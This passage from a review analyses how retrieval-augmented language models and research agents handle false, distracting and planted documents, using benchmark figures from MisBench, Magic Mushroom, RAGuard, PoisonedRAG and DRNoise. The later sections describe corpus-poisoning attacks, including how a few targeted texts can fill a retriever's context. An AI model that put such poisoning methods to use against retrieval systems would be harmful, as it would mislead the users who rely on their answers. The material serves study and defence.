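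Amirshahi and colleagues consider the effect of order minimal because the confidence intervals mostly overlap. Overlap is a weak test here because both orders were tested on the same questions. In all three comparisons for which the paper prints figures, accuracy was about 6 to 8 points higher when the helpful document came second. This suggests a small advantage for the later position, but confirming it would require a paired test. The ten-segment contexts always put the majority first, so they can't show whether order matters.

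When a reranker chose the ten segments instead, about 94% of its selections for the general health questions were generated false text. The pool contained six generated documents, designed to rank highly, for every helpful one. GPT-4.1 answered only 17.3% of the questions correctly, even with wording that favoured the right answer.

### How the question is framed

The wording of a question can favour the right or wrong answer before the model reads any passage. Amirshahi and colleagues kept the neutral question and added versions that presupposed the right answer or the wrong one. For example, if a treatment works, the user might say that a doctor recommended it and ask how it works, or say that they have heard of it but don't believe it works, and that they expect the model to agree.

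Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general health questions correctly when the wording favoured the right answer and 66.7% when it favoured the wrong one. With one harmful web document, the figures were 50.9% and 32.6%. With a helpful document, they were 97.4% and 93.0%, and with a Liar document both were 1.7%. The wording thus mattered most when documents were absent or less decisive, and it mattered little when a document was strong enough, whether true or false.

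Framing usually pulls the answer towards the user's assumption, but not reliably enough to predict a particular model's score. According to the paper, accuracy is highest with the favourable wording and lowest with the unfavourable wording for every model and dataset, but its tables contain exceptions. On COVID-19 questions with a helpful document, GPT-5 scored 86.0% with the favourable wording and 95.8% with the unfavourable one.

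Apart from their different assumptions, one of these versions cites a doctor and asks for an explanation, while the other reports hearsay and asks for agreement. A model may respond to the doctor's authority or to the form of the request, and the averages do not separate these effects.

### One true passage against one false

A larger test of evenly matched evidence gave a more favourable result. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MisBench, a benchmark of 431,113 questions and more than ten million generated passages, built from Wikidata facts and an existing set of multi-hop questions. The researchers tested models from 2024, including the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, each on questions it could answer without evidence.

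The models chose among the answer they already knew, the false answer, an irrelevant answer, and options for being unsure or finding no suitable choice. With one false passage and no true one, all of them relied on their own knowledge less than 20% of the time, by the benchmark's measure of memory against misinformation. With one true and one false passage, they generally favoured the true one, and larger models did so more strongly.

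For this comparison, Peng and colleagues used a score called evidence tendency:

evidence tendency = (Rc − Rm) / (Rc + Rm)

Here Rc measures how often the model relied on the correct evidence, and Rm measures how often it relied on the misinformation. A score of 0.5 means the model chose the correct side three times as often as the false one. The calculation excludes other responses, so a model that was usually unsure could still score high if it chose correctly the few times it picked a side.

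The result seems to contradict the one for Liar documents, where GPT-4.1 chose correctly less than half the time. One difference is that Llama-3-70B wrote both the true and the false passages in MisBench, so neither kind had an obvious advantage in style or directness. The health experiment instead paired a web document that an assessor had merely judged helpful with a document written to be persuasive on that specific question. MisBench also used multiple-choice questions, so the models did not have to write a balanced answer that a grader might reject.

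MisBench's true passages also agreed with what the models already knew. The models could have preferred them after comparing the passages, or simply accepted whichever passage matched their own answer. Both lead to a correct answer here, but the second would not help with questions the model can't already answer, which are usually the reason for adding retrieval.

Peng and colleagues separately asked the models whether a single passage was misinformation. When the passages contained simple factual falsehoods and the models could answer the questions, success rates ranged from 14% for Qwen2.5-7B to 91% for GPT-4o. A model may therefore recognise many false passages when asked to judge them, even if it would follow one when asked only for an answer. However, this measure used only false passages, so a model that called everything misinformation would have scored 100%.

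### Do models count passages?

In Yigit-Sert's results for prompts with three passages, GPT-4o lost only three more known answers when two passages were false than when one was, and it still answered 40 of 74 questions correctly with two false passages. A model that simply followed the majority would have kept the right answer against one false passage and dropped it against two. Some of the clean passages probably lacked the answer, so false passages often outnumbered those supporting the right answer by more than two to one.

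GPT-4.1's results with Liar segments look more like majority voting. Its accuracy was nearly perfect when eight of the ten segments were helpful and close to zero when only two were. The results would also fit a model that weighs each segment by how convincing it is, since adding segments adds arguments as well as votes. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the number of segments without adding evidence.

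Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, studied conflicts in real search results. They searched Google for evidence on 3,180 claims. For 611 of them, GPT-4 judged that some pages supported the claim and others refuted it. For example, the BBC and Iran's Mehr News Agency took opposite sides on the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba had retired from the French national team in protest at remarks by President Macron.

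The researchers then read 50 wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B. They report that the model often gave the majority's answer even when the minority source was more credible, as when three weak sources opposed one authoritative source. The model had received descriptions of the sources' reliability where these were available, so it had some evidence against the majority's answer. The finding is suggestive, but the researchers do not report how many of the 50 errors fit this pattern. The sample also excludes every case in which the model answered correctly despite a false majority.

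Another result from the same paper suggests that models do more than count the paragraphs on each side. Ge and colleagues had each model judge a claim separately against each of the top five paragraphs, then took the majority verdict. Llama's majority vote was 79.9% accurate, but 486 of the 611 claims were false, so a system that rejected every claim would have scored 79.5%. On macro-F1, which gives true and false claims equal weight, the vote scored 46 out of 100, while Llama scored 66 when it read all five paragraphs together.

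The vote must have rejected nearly every claim, including most of the true ones, while Llama was better at recognising true claims when it read the five paragraphs together. So its answer to all five was not just the sum of its answers to each. The comparison is still an imperfect test of whether the model follows the majority, because a model forced to judge a paragraph that does not address the claim may well answer "no". Those answers would count as votes when the model judges each paragraph separately, but the same paragraphs could have little influence when it reads them together.

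*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by varying how many sources gave the same wrong answer. The sources were other AI agents in a simulated discussion, not retrieved passages. The study used only questions that the tested model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, so the model's starting accuracy was effectively 100%. Because the agents all repeated one wrong answer, adding agents increased social pressure without adding much evidence.

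The researchers divided the questions by how well the model knew related facts. If it knew that a certain mathematician had held an office, for instance, they asked other questions about his career. They then compared the questions for which the model knew the related facts most and least reliably. As the number of opposing sources rose from one to ten, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a model from 2025, fell from 76% to 60% in the least reliable group and from 90% to 80% in the most reliable group.

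The number of voices therefore mattered, but the first voice did more harm than the next nine combined on the weakly anchored facts, and about as much as those nine on the others. The model kept most of its answers even against a unanimous group of ten, so it was not simply following the majority. If it had counted its own answer as one vote, it would have been tied after the first voice and outnumbered from the second onwards. These percentages exclude responses without a valid answer, so they may overstate how often the model kept the correct answer.

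Anchoring may also help explain the health results. Models presumably saw far more discussion of COVID-19 treatments than of duct tape for warts in training, and could have learned more related facts that contradict a false document. Xu and colleagues did not test health documents, so this connection is only plausible. Their results do show that a model can answer two questions equally well without retrieval and still give up one answer more easily than the other.

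When all the other agents in the group were wrong, Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 62% on weakly anchored facts and 81% on well-anchored ones. Both figures rose markedly when just one of those agents gave the right answer. This resembles the benefit of adding one helpful document to a false one. The number of agents on each side doesn't easily explain the improvement, because the majority still gave the wrong answer. It is less certain that one correct passage would have the same effect among several retrieved copies of a false one, since passages contain arguments and apparent sources as well as answers.

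## What happens when all three kinds are mixed

The sweeps described so far replaced gold passages with either distractors or false passages, but search results can contain all three kinds at once. Zhang and colleagues tested such mixtures on ten models from 2024 and early 2025, using the 1,584 single-hop questions in the public test set of *Magic Mushroom*. They put ten documents in each prompt and drew the noise documents at random from a pool in which about a third are false.

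| Noise ratio | Gold documents | False documents, on average | False share of answer-bearing passages | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B | Qwen-2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| 30% | 7 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 76.8 | 77.5 | 82.9 |
| 50% | 5 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 73.9 | 75.0 | 79.8 |
| 70% | 3 | 2.3 | 0.43 | 59.9 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
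| 90% | 1 | 2.9 | 0.74 | 44.9 | 58.8 | 52.2 |
| 100% | 0 | 3.2 | 1 | 18.0 | 28.9 | 14.2 |
| No retrieval | none | none | none | 36.8 | 54.8 | 41.2 |

The scores are GPT-4's grades, rescaled to 100. The columns on false documents are derived from the mix of documents in the collection, with "low quality" documents counted as distractors.

### Is there a threshold at 50%?

All ten models had their steepest loss between noise ratios of 90% and 100%, when a single replacement removed the only remaining gold document. Zhang and colleagues identify a "critical threshold" earlier, at 50%, beyond which they see an "avalanche-style collapse". The decline of Llama-3.1 8B does speed up after 50%, but it is by far the fastest in the last step. The model lost about 0.2 points for each percentage point of noise up to 50%, 0.7 from 50% to 90%, and 2.7 from 90% to 100%.

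The position of the bend also varies, and it isn't at 50% for Qwen-2.5 72B or DeepSeek-V3. Qwen lost 4.5 points by 50%, another 5.6 between 50% and 70%, and then 22 between 70% and 90%. DeepSeek-V3, the largest model without built-in reasoning in the test, scored 77.1 at 70%, less than 8 points below its score with clean documents.

Part of the bend comes from plotting the scores against the noise ratio. Each replacement removes a gold document from a smaller remaining group, so the first five raise the share of answer-bearing passages that are false from 0 to 0.24, and the last five raise it from 0.24 to 1. If Llama-3.1 8B's score had fallen linearly as that share rose, it would have been 68 at 50% noise, 56 at 70% and 35 at 90%. The actual scores are 4 to 10 points higher, but even this linear decline would look like a collapse when plotted against the noise ratio.

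Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the second-smallest model, had the best score when all ten documents were gold, with 88.0 to DeepSeek-R1's 85.2. It abstained on only 0.6% of the questions, compared with 7.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and copying an answer is easy when every document contains it. At 90% noise, however, it scored 30.9 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.9, so comparing these models only on clean documents would have led to a poor choice for a noisy corpus.

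### Where retrieval becomes worse than none

With one gold document in ten, Llama-3.1 8B scored 44.9, which is still better than its 36.8 without retrieval. With none it scored 18.0. A straight line between the two retrieval scores gives the noise ratio at which retrieval stops helping:

break-even ratio = 90% + 10% × (44.9 − 36.8) / (44.9 − 18.0) ≈ 93%

A noise ratio of 93% is possible as an average over many questions, though not in a single prompt of ten documents. If 30% of the questions came with ten noise documents and the rest with nine noise documents and one gold document, the model would do as well on average as it did with no documents.

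The same calculation gives 91% for Llama-3.1 70B, 93% for Qwen-2.5 72B and 96% for Qwen-2.5 7B. The paper does not list DeepSeek-R1's score without retrieval, but the reported gains and losses imply about 58.4, which puts the break-even just below 90%. Models that score higher without retrieval reach the break-even sooner, as one would expect, since retrieval has less to add.

The no-retrieval baselines complicate the paper's conclusion that larger models are more robust to heavy noise. Llama-3.1 70B beat the 8B model by 14 points at 90% noise (one gold document in ten) and by 11 at 100%, but it was already 18 points ahead without retrieval. Relative to its own baseline, the larger model gained less at 90% noise (4 points, against 8 for the smaller model) and lost more at 100% (26 points, against 19).

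The break-even point also depends on how the gold documents are spread over the questions. If a retriever found ten gold documents for some questions and none for the others, Llama-3.1 8B would break even at an average noise ratio of 72%, and Llama-3.1 70B at 51%. If every prompt contained 72% noise instead, the 8B model would score about 59, far above its baseline. A system's average noise ratio can therefore be misleading, because going from three gold documents to none lowers the score more than going from three to ten raises it.

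Zhang and colleagues also broke down the change from the no-retrieval score. With ten noise documents, Llama-3.1 8B lost 23.4 points to wrong answers on questions it had answered correctly without retrieval and 0.8 to abstentions, and gained 5.5 on questions it had previously missed. The losses total 66% of its original 36.8 points, which is roughly an override rate measured in points rather than questions. The share lost was 13% at 50% noise and 7% with clean documents.

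In the all-noise prompts, Qwen-2.5 72B failed on an even larger share of the questions it could answer from parametric knowledge (31.5 of 41.2 points), but it abstained on 18.0 of those points instead of answering wrongly. Its total score of 14.2 is lower than Llama-3.1 8B's 18.0, but many users would prefer Qwen because it declined to answer 45% of the questions, whereas Llama declined 6% and got most of the rest wrong. The prompt told both models to answer from the documents, which may have discouraged them from using their parametric knowledge.

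Abstentions also lower the baseline. Qwen-2.5 7B refused most questions without retrieval, so its baseline was only 16.3, and retrieval seemed to help even at 90% noise. If refusals scored zero, its actual answers averaged about 47 without retrieval and 44 at 90% noise. By that measure, retrieval slightly hurt performance at that noise level, although the model answered different sets of questions in the two conditions.

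On the multi-hop questions there is no break-even point, because both models scored higher with nothing but noise than without retrieval. Llama-3.1 8B scored 84.1 with clean documents, 51.2 with only noise, and 25.1 without retrieval. Llama-3.1 70B scored 90.9, 65.9 and 47.7. Fewer abstentions cannot explain all of the 70B model's gain from noise. Without retrieval it abstained on only 14.3% of the questions, and answering all of those fully right would have raised its score only to 62.0. Some documents labeled as noise must therefore have helped it, very probably because GPT-4 altered the multi-hop passages without seeing the questions and so left some of the evidence intact.

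### Equal noise ratios and unequal scores

Zhang and colleagues also built four scenarios with fixed compositions, loosely based on what retrievers returned for different topics. Scenario 1 imitates a web search that returns both good pages and well-written misleading ones. Scenario 2 represents a poorly moderated forum, Scenario 3 a large uncurated corpus, and Scenario 4 a subject with a lot of misinformation, such as health. The table shows the published percentages as documents out of ten. The paper doesn't give the share of paragraphs from near the gold passage in Scenario 2, but it has to be 10% for the total to reach 100%.

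| Documents and scores | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| False | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "Low quality" | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Paragraphs near the gold passage | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.8 | 75.2 | 69.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 36.6 | 63.4 | 55.4 | 33.6 |

Scenarios 1 and 2 have the same noise ratio, 0.7. They differ only in that Scenario 1 has two more false documents in place of one "low quality" and one unrelated document, which lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score by 28 points. Scenario 3 has a higher noise ratio than Scenario 1 and one fewer gold document, but the model scored 23 points higher on Scenario 3.

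The false share of answer-bearing passages is 0.5 in both scenarios, so it does not explain that last result either. The scores follow the number of false documents most closely. As that number rises from one to four, Qwen's score falls at every step, while Llama's falls twice and then levels off. The four scenarios differ in several respects, so they cannot establish a rule, and the paper does not explain why three gold and three false documents are so much harder than two of each.

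The researchers also ran sweeps with only one type of noise at a time. False documents did the most damage and unrelated ones the least. With every type except false documents, performance dropped severely only at a noise ratio of about 90%, when one gold document was left. This late drop resembles the curve that Chen and colleagues found with distractors in 2023, and it suggests that false documents cause most of the decline between 50% and 90% in the mixed sweep.

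Other claims about these curves are weaker. The paper says that 10% of false documents is already harmful, citing a score of 40.56 for Llama-3.1 8B with a denoising method, but the same combination scored only 41.5 with no noise. It also reports that single types of noise were somewhat less harmful than the mixture, which is odd for false documents, because the mixture contains fewer of them. The prompts at the highest noise levels were not quite comparable. The researchers used eight documents at 90% noise and seven at 100%, because the stock has only seven documents of some types.

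### Changing the balance of evidence

Questions in RAMDocs can have several valid answers, and a response counts as correct only if it contains all of them and no answer that only a false document supports. With all the documents in one prompt, Llama-3.3 70B met this standard on 32.6% of the questions, GPT-4o-mini on 25.0% and Qwen-2.5 72B on 20.6%. Without retrieval, the figures were 5.8%, 2.5% and 4.2%, respectively. These low scores without retrieval are weak evidence of what the models know, because a model asked for Michael Jordan's birth year will usually give just one year, even if it knows of several people with that name.

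Wang and colleagues then varied the balance of documents for Llama-3.3 70B on sets of 200 questions with two valid answers each. In one test, every document was true, and one answer always had a single supporting document while the other had one, two or three. The score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew. The researchers attribute this to the model favouring the better-supported answer and leaving out the other.

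In the other test, each valid answer had one document, and the researchers added one, two or three documents supporting the same false answer. The false share of passages containing an answer was then 0.33, 0.5 or 0.6. The score fell by 46%, which probably means percentage points, since the paper uses the percent sign that way elsewhere. The all-true test also lengthened the prompt but lowered the score only slightly, so it serves as a rough control and indicates that length was not the main cause of the larger drop.

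The large drop may partly reflect responses that gave both valid answers but added the false one. The exact-match score counts these as wrong, just like responses that gave only the false answer. Adding an extra answer is an understandable mistake on a question that is meant to have several.

### Retrieval from a corpus of political arguments

*Magic Mushroom* includes at least one gold document at every step of its sweep before the last, but the Reddit posts retrieved in RAGuard may not include any. Zeng and colleagues asked eight models, released between 2023 and 2025, whether political claims were true or false, first without documents and then with the retriever's top one or five posts. The prompts warned that the context might be unrelated or factually incorrect. In a separate test, the models received only posts labelled "misleading", a label based on GPT-4's errors. The table gives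 accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No documents | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Only "misleading" posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 36.0 |
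| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 33.4 |

Every model did worse with retrieved posts than without them, but some gaps were tiny. With five posts, o4-mini lost half a percentage point, or about 14 of the 2,648 claims, and the paper gives no error bars. DeepSeek-R1 lost 12 points with five posts. Responses that matched neither "true" nor "false" counted as errors, so part of that loss could be due to formatting.

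In the paper's results, four models did worse with five posts than with one and four did better, although the paper suggests that five often do more harm. Fetching five posts instead of one raised the share of claims for which the retriever returned at least one misleading post from 21.3% to 44.8%. But a larger set can also include a supporting post, and the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out for most models.

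Retrieval did harm even though the corpus contains more supporting posts than misleading ones, probably because only 36% of the claims have any supporting post. For the other 64%, the noise ratio is effectively 100% whatever the retriever does. On *Magic Mushroom*'s figures, Llama-3.1 70B would score about 48 if 64% of its prompts contained only noise and the rest only gold documents, compared with 54.8 without retrieval. The supporting posts in RAGuard are also weaker evidence than an encyclopaedia passage that states the answer.

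### Live search with newer models

Retrieval can still make a much stronger model worse. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 144 questions whose answers change quickly, such as current records in sport and entertainment. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with its built-in web search. With three other search tools, it did worse than without search, answering 43.1%, 41.0% and 36.1% correctly.

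The same three tools raised the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, from 16.7% without search to 47.2%, 40.3% and 31.9%. As with the two Llama models, search results that help a model that answers few questions correctly on its own can harm one that answers more. But the tools differ in more than the share of false pages they return, so these figures do not give a break-even ratio.

To find out why searches failed, Hu and colleagues reran the questions the model had answered wrongly, giving it only the gold evidence. If the model then succeeded, they added the original search results to the gold pages. If it failed again, the other pages had distracted it. The published percentages and test results imply that they reviewed 18 failures by GPT-5.4 and 26 by Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 16 of the GPT-5.4 cases and all 26 Gemini cases, the model failed to use the evidence correctly, either because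 other pages distracted it or because it misread the gold pages. Distraction was the main cause. Poor queries or missing pages contributed to only 5 GPT-5.4 cases and 6 Gemini cases, some of which also involved problems using the evidence.

Because these are counts of failures, they don't measure how often a model resists the same kind of page. To measure that, the researchers built fixed contexts around the gold evidence and changed only the noise.

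### The same gold evidence with different noise

One of their examples concerns the record for Album of the Year wins. A page from before February 2024 counts as a false passage because it reports an outdated tie between two people with four wins each. A merely relevant page reports which performing artist has won most often. It is a near-miss distractor because it answers a narrower question. The researchers also created misinformation, either by giving old pages new dates or by having a language model swap names or other details in gold pages.

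The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three models using high reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues left out larger models such as GPT-5.4 because testing one could cost nearly $900. All four mixtures had similar numbers of noise pages and similar context lengths.

| Context | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 35.4 | 16.7 | 13.2 |
| Gold evidence only | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
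| Gold and outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Gold, outdated and merely relevant pages | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| The same kinds, plus redated and fabricated pages | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| As in the row above, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

Outdated pages alone did fairly little harm, although every one supported a wrong answer. The pages carried dates, so a model could usually have answered correctly by relying on the newest one. Hu and colleagues found that two earlier benchmarks allow the same shortcut, because nearly all their misleading pages are older than the gold pages.

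Replacing some of the outdated pages with merely relevant ones lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by another 9 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 16.7). The new mixture was harder even though it contained fewer false pages, whereas in *Magic Mushroom* false documents were far more harmful than distractors. The researchers had preferred relevant pages that were newer than the gold evidence, so relying on the latest page now led to a wrong answer. How much a passage misleads therefore depends partly on which clues the model uses to choose between passages. The same change lowered Qwen3.8-27B's accuracy by only 2 points, or about three questions, so the effect may not be general.

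Misinformation with fresh dates did much more damage. When the web addresses were visible, some had invented names, such as "totally-real-news.info", that revealed the passages were fake. Hiding the addresses lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by another 9 points to 34.0%, slightly below the 35.4% it had reached without any documents, even though every prompt contained the gold evidence. The other two models were still about twice as accurate as without documents, because that baseline was so low.

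In a further test, the researchers swapped the dates or web addresses of pages without changing their text. Swapping dates between gold and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping addresses between gold and adversarial pages lowered it by 23.6 points. Relying on dates and addresses is reasonable when they are accurate, but anyone who publishes a page can choose its date and, to some extent, its address.

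The number of noise pages mattered much less than their kind, at least when the pages were outdated. GPT-5.4-mini answered 62.5%, 57.8%, 60.9% and 57.8% of 64 questions correctly with 5, 10, 15 and 20 outdated pages. Accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.534), even though the noise ratio rose from 0.83 to 0.95, assuming each prompt had one gold page. A test with 64 questions could easily miss a loss of a few points, but not one as large as the loss from fabricated pages.

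The hardest mixture may also be partly unfair, because even a careful reader may have no grounds for choosing between a gold page and a fabricated one that differs only in a name and has no web address. Two annotators checked 30 of the questions and found that the added pages never kept them from identifying the right answer, but Hu and colleagues accept that some of the other questions could be impossible to resolve.

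## How a tiny share of a corpus can dominate the context

The experiments described so far set the mixture inside the prompt. People who run a real system seldom know that mixture. At best they know something about the corpus, for example that about one document in a thousand is wrong. The rate in the prompt can be much higher, because a retriever picks the documents closest to the question rather than drawing them at random, and a false document about the question is roughly as close as a true one.

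### The corpus ratio and the context ratio

Amplification compares the two ratios:

amplification = false share of the context / false share of the corpus

Suppose 5 of the 5,000 documents in a corpus are false, and the retriever returns all five in its top 10. They make up 0.1% of the corpus but 50% of the context, so retrieval amplifies their share by a factor of 500.

This number depends heavily on the size of the corpus. Let the corpus contain N documents, m of them false, and let all m appear among the k documents that the retriever returns. Then

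amplification = (m / k) / (m / N) = N / k

and m cancels out. A single false document among 5,000 also gives an amplification of 500 if it reaches the top ten, although it fills only a tenth of the context. Five false documents among five million would give 500,000 with the same mixture in the prompt. A high amplification therefore means that the corpus ratio is a poor guide to the prompt. It does not measure the harm to the answer, which depends on the context.

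Most of the amplification comes from the retriever leaving out documents on other topics. If R of the N documents are about the question, and the retriever picks at random among those, the expected amplification is N / R. It will be higher if the retriever tends to rank false documents above true ones on the same topic, and lower if it does the reverse. The false share of the context also depends on how many true documents there are on the topic. There are thousands of other pages about a famous battle but may be almost none about an obscure supplier, so a false page about the supplier is more likely to be retrieved.

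### Five texts among millions

*PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) reports the best-known result of this kind. They took 100 questions from each of three collections, chose a wrong answer for each question, and added five false texts per question to the corresponding databases, which held 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million texts. The system retrieved five texts for each question. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions, respectively. Before the attack, it had answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly.

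Five planted texts were about 0.0002% of the smallest database, which contained Wikipedia text, yet planted texts made up 96% of what the retriever returned, a share about 515,000 times as large. The context contained almost nothing else, so the experiment belongs at the all-false end of a ratio sweep, where models are expected to adopt false answers often. The new finding was how few planted texts are needed to fill the context. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five texts, genuine ones entered the context and the model adopted the false answer less often.

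Retrieved texts rarely led PaLM 2 to the planted answer unless they supported it. Texts that the retriever returned just as reliably, but that supported no answer, led the model to give the planted answer to only 3% of the Wikipedia questions. False texts on the right topic can do much of the damage of optimised ones, even without being adapted to the retriever. In another comparison, unadapted texts that supported the wrong answer filled 48% of the context, and PaLM 2 still gave the planted answer to 69% of the questions.

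The adoption figures slightly overstate the attack's success in some cases because the researchers counted any response that contained the planted answer, even one that rejected it. When they read the answers themselves, GPT-4's rate on the Wikipedia questions fell from 97% to 92%, while PaLM 2's rose by one point.

A year earlier, *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) found that false passages could greatly reduce question-answering scores even when they made up 0.1% of the corpus or less. The researchers generated one fake document per question and added it to 21 million Wikipedia passages or 3.3 million news passages. Deliberate falsehoods cut the scores of four question-answering systems by 14% to 87%, relative to their scores with the clean corpus. Accidental errors did less harm. When GPT-3.5 wrote a background article for each question with no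 instruction to mislead, its mistakes cut the best system's score by 5% on the Wikipedia questions and 15% on the COVID-19 news questions.

### A stress test of the retriever alone

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured only what the retriever returned, without a language model. They used SciFact, which has 5,183 scientific documents and 300 test queries, and NFCorpus, which has 3,633 documents and 323 queries. For each query, they added up to five documents targeted at it. These documents show how easily targeted text gets into the context, although they were not strictly false passages because their text did not argue for a wrong answer.

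Five such documents made up 0.10% of SciFact and 0.14% of NFCorpus. With a hybrid retriever, which combines BM25 with a method based on meaning, the top ten results included all five on SciFact and an average of 4.2 on NFCorpus. On SciFact, the score for retrieval quality was 0.465 before the attack and 0.183 after it, while on NFCorpus it dropped from 0.267 to 0.160. A small modern dense retriever was no safer, with its score on SciFact falling from 0.713 to 0.271.

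These scores are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. A relevant document at rank r counts for 1 / log₂(r + 1). If a query's only relevant document ranks first, the score is 1. Five planted documents above it push it down to sixth place and the score to 1 / log₂ 7, or about 0.36. The SciFact score fell to 39% of its clean value, so this displacement could explain nearly all of the drop.

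A language model that reads all ten documents can still use a relevant document ranked sixth. The hybrid retriever put at least one relevant document in the SciFact top ten for 66% of queries before the attack and 55% with five planted documents. Most of the evidence stayed in the top ten, so the model would lose less of it than the fall in nDCG suggests. This test does not measure the other danger, that the model accepts the planted documents' claims as true.

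Sung and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows each query in full, which is a strong assumption. Even when the attacker knew only about a fifth of the main words in longer SciFact queries, a planted document reached the top ten for 40% of them. With two-fifths of the words, it did so for 90%. An attacker therefore does not need to predict which of many possible phrasings a user will choose.

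In a broader test, the researchers added five documents for every query at once, so planted documents made up 22% of SciFact. That is more than 200 times the earlier share, but the number of planted documents in the top ten rose only from 5.0 to 6.3. Many of the extra documents concerned other queries and rarely ranked highly. The amplification fell from about 519 to 2.8.

### When retrieval works against false text

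Retrieval can also reduce the share of false text. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, gave each of 1,000 queries its own pool of ten web pages from Google and added up to 20 AI-written documents. When polished articles designed to rank well in search made up 67% of the pool, they took 81% of the places in BM25's top ten. Documents in which a model had swapped facts for plausible wrong ones took only 19% at the same share of the pool, and less than 0.1% when a language model did the ranking.

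The table compares the amplification in these experiments. The Wikipedia row comes from Zou and colleagues. The SciFact and NFCorpus rows show Sung and colleagues' results with the hybrid retriever, and the last two rows show Yu and colleagues' results with BM25.

| Added documents | Share of corpus or pool | Share of context | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, five per question | 0.0002% | 96% | 515,000 |
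| SciFact, one for a single query | 0.02% | 10% | 518 |
| SciFact, five for a single query | 0.10% | 50% | 519 |
| NFCorpus, five for a single query | 0.14% | 42% | 307 |
| SciFact, five for each of 300 queries | 22% | 63% | 2.8 |
| Web pages, polished AI articles | 67% | 81% | 1.2 |
| Web pages, misleading AI articles | 67% | 19% | 0.3 |

The pools in the last two rows contained only documents related to the query, so the retriever had little irrelevant text to discard and the amplification could not be large. Those rows mainly show how the retriever ranked documents on the same topic. It ranked the polished articles high and the misleading ones low, perhaps because the misleading ones matched the queries less closely. The rows also measure AI-written text rather than false text. A model used to judge the documents labeled 38% of the "misleading" articles correct, compared with 52% of the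 original web pages.

The result gives some reason for optimism about careless misinformation, which isn't aimed at a particular question. Accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68% to 66%, and the answering model almost never cited the misleading documents. The result is less reassuring about a document that addresses one question directly.

### One false document in 100,000

*DRNoise* (2026) tests that case with research agents, language models that run their own searches and decide when to stop. Each of its 100 tasks has two sets of records, and an agent can work out the answer from either set, though no record states it outright. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. The first set includes a directory of supplier codes, certificate dates, and scheduled and actual arrival times. The second leads to the same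 supplier, Brindle Components, through payment accounts and gate records.

The researchers ran every task twice. In the "noisy" run, they added one document that directly states a wrong answer. For the supplier task, this document is a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication as the company that met both conditions. Everything else stayed the same, including a background of general web documents from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), an existing test of research agents. *CORE* (2026) reports that this collection has 100,195 documents, so the false document was about 0.001% of the corpus. Each search returned five documents. If the false document was one of them, it made up 20% of the results, about 20,000 times its share of the corpus.

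The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy without the false summary | Accuracy with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

Conditional deference is the share of tasks solved without the false summary on which the agent gives the planted answer once the summary is present:

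conditional deference = (tasks correct without the summary and planted answer with it) / (tasks correct without the summary)

This rate resembles the override rate, but the baseline is a clean search rather than no search, and only the planted answer counts. The companies and events are fictional, so parametric knowledge is of little use. Qwen3-32B solved only about 13 tasks in the clean condition, so its lower rate is weak evidence of resistance.

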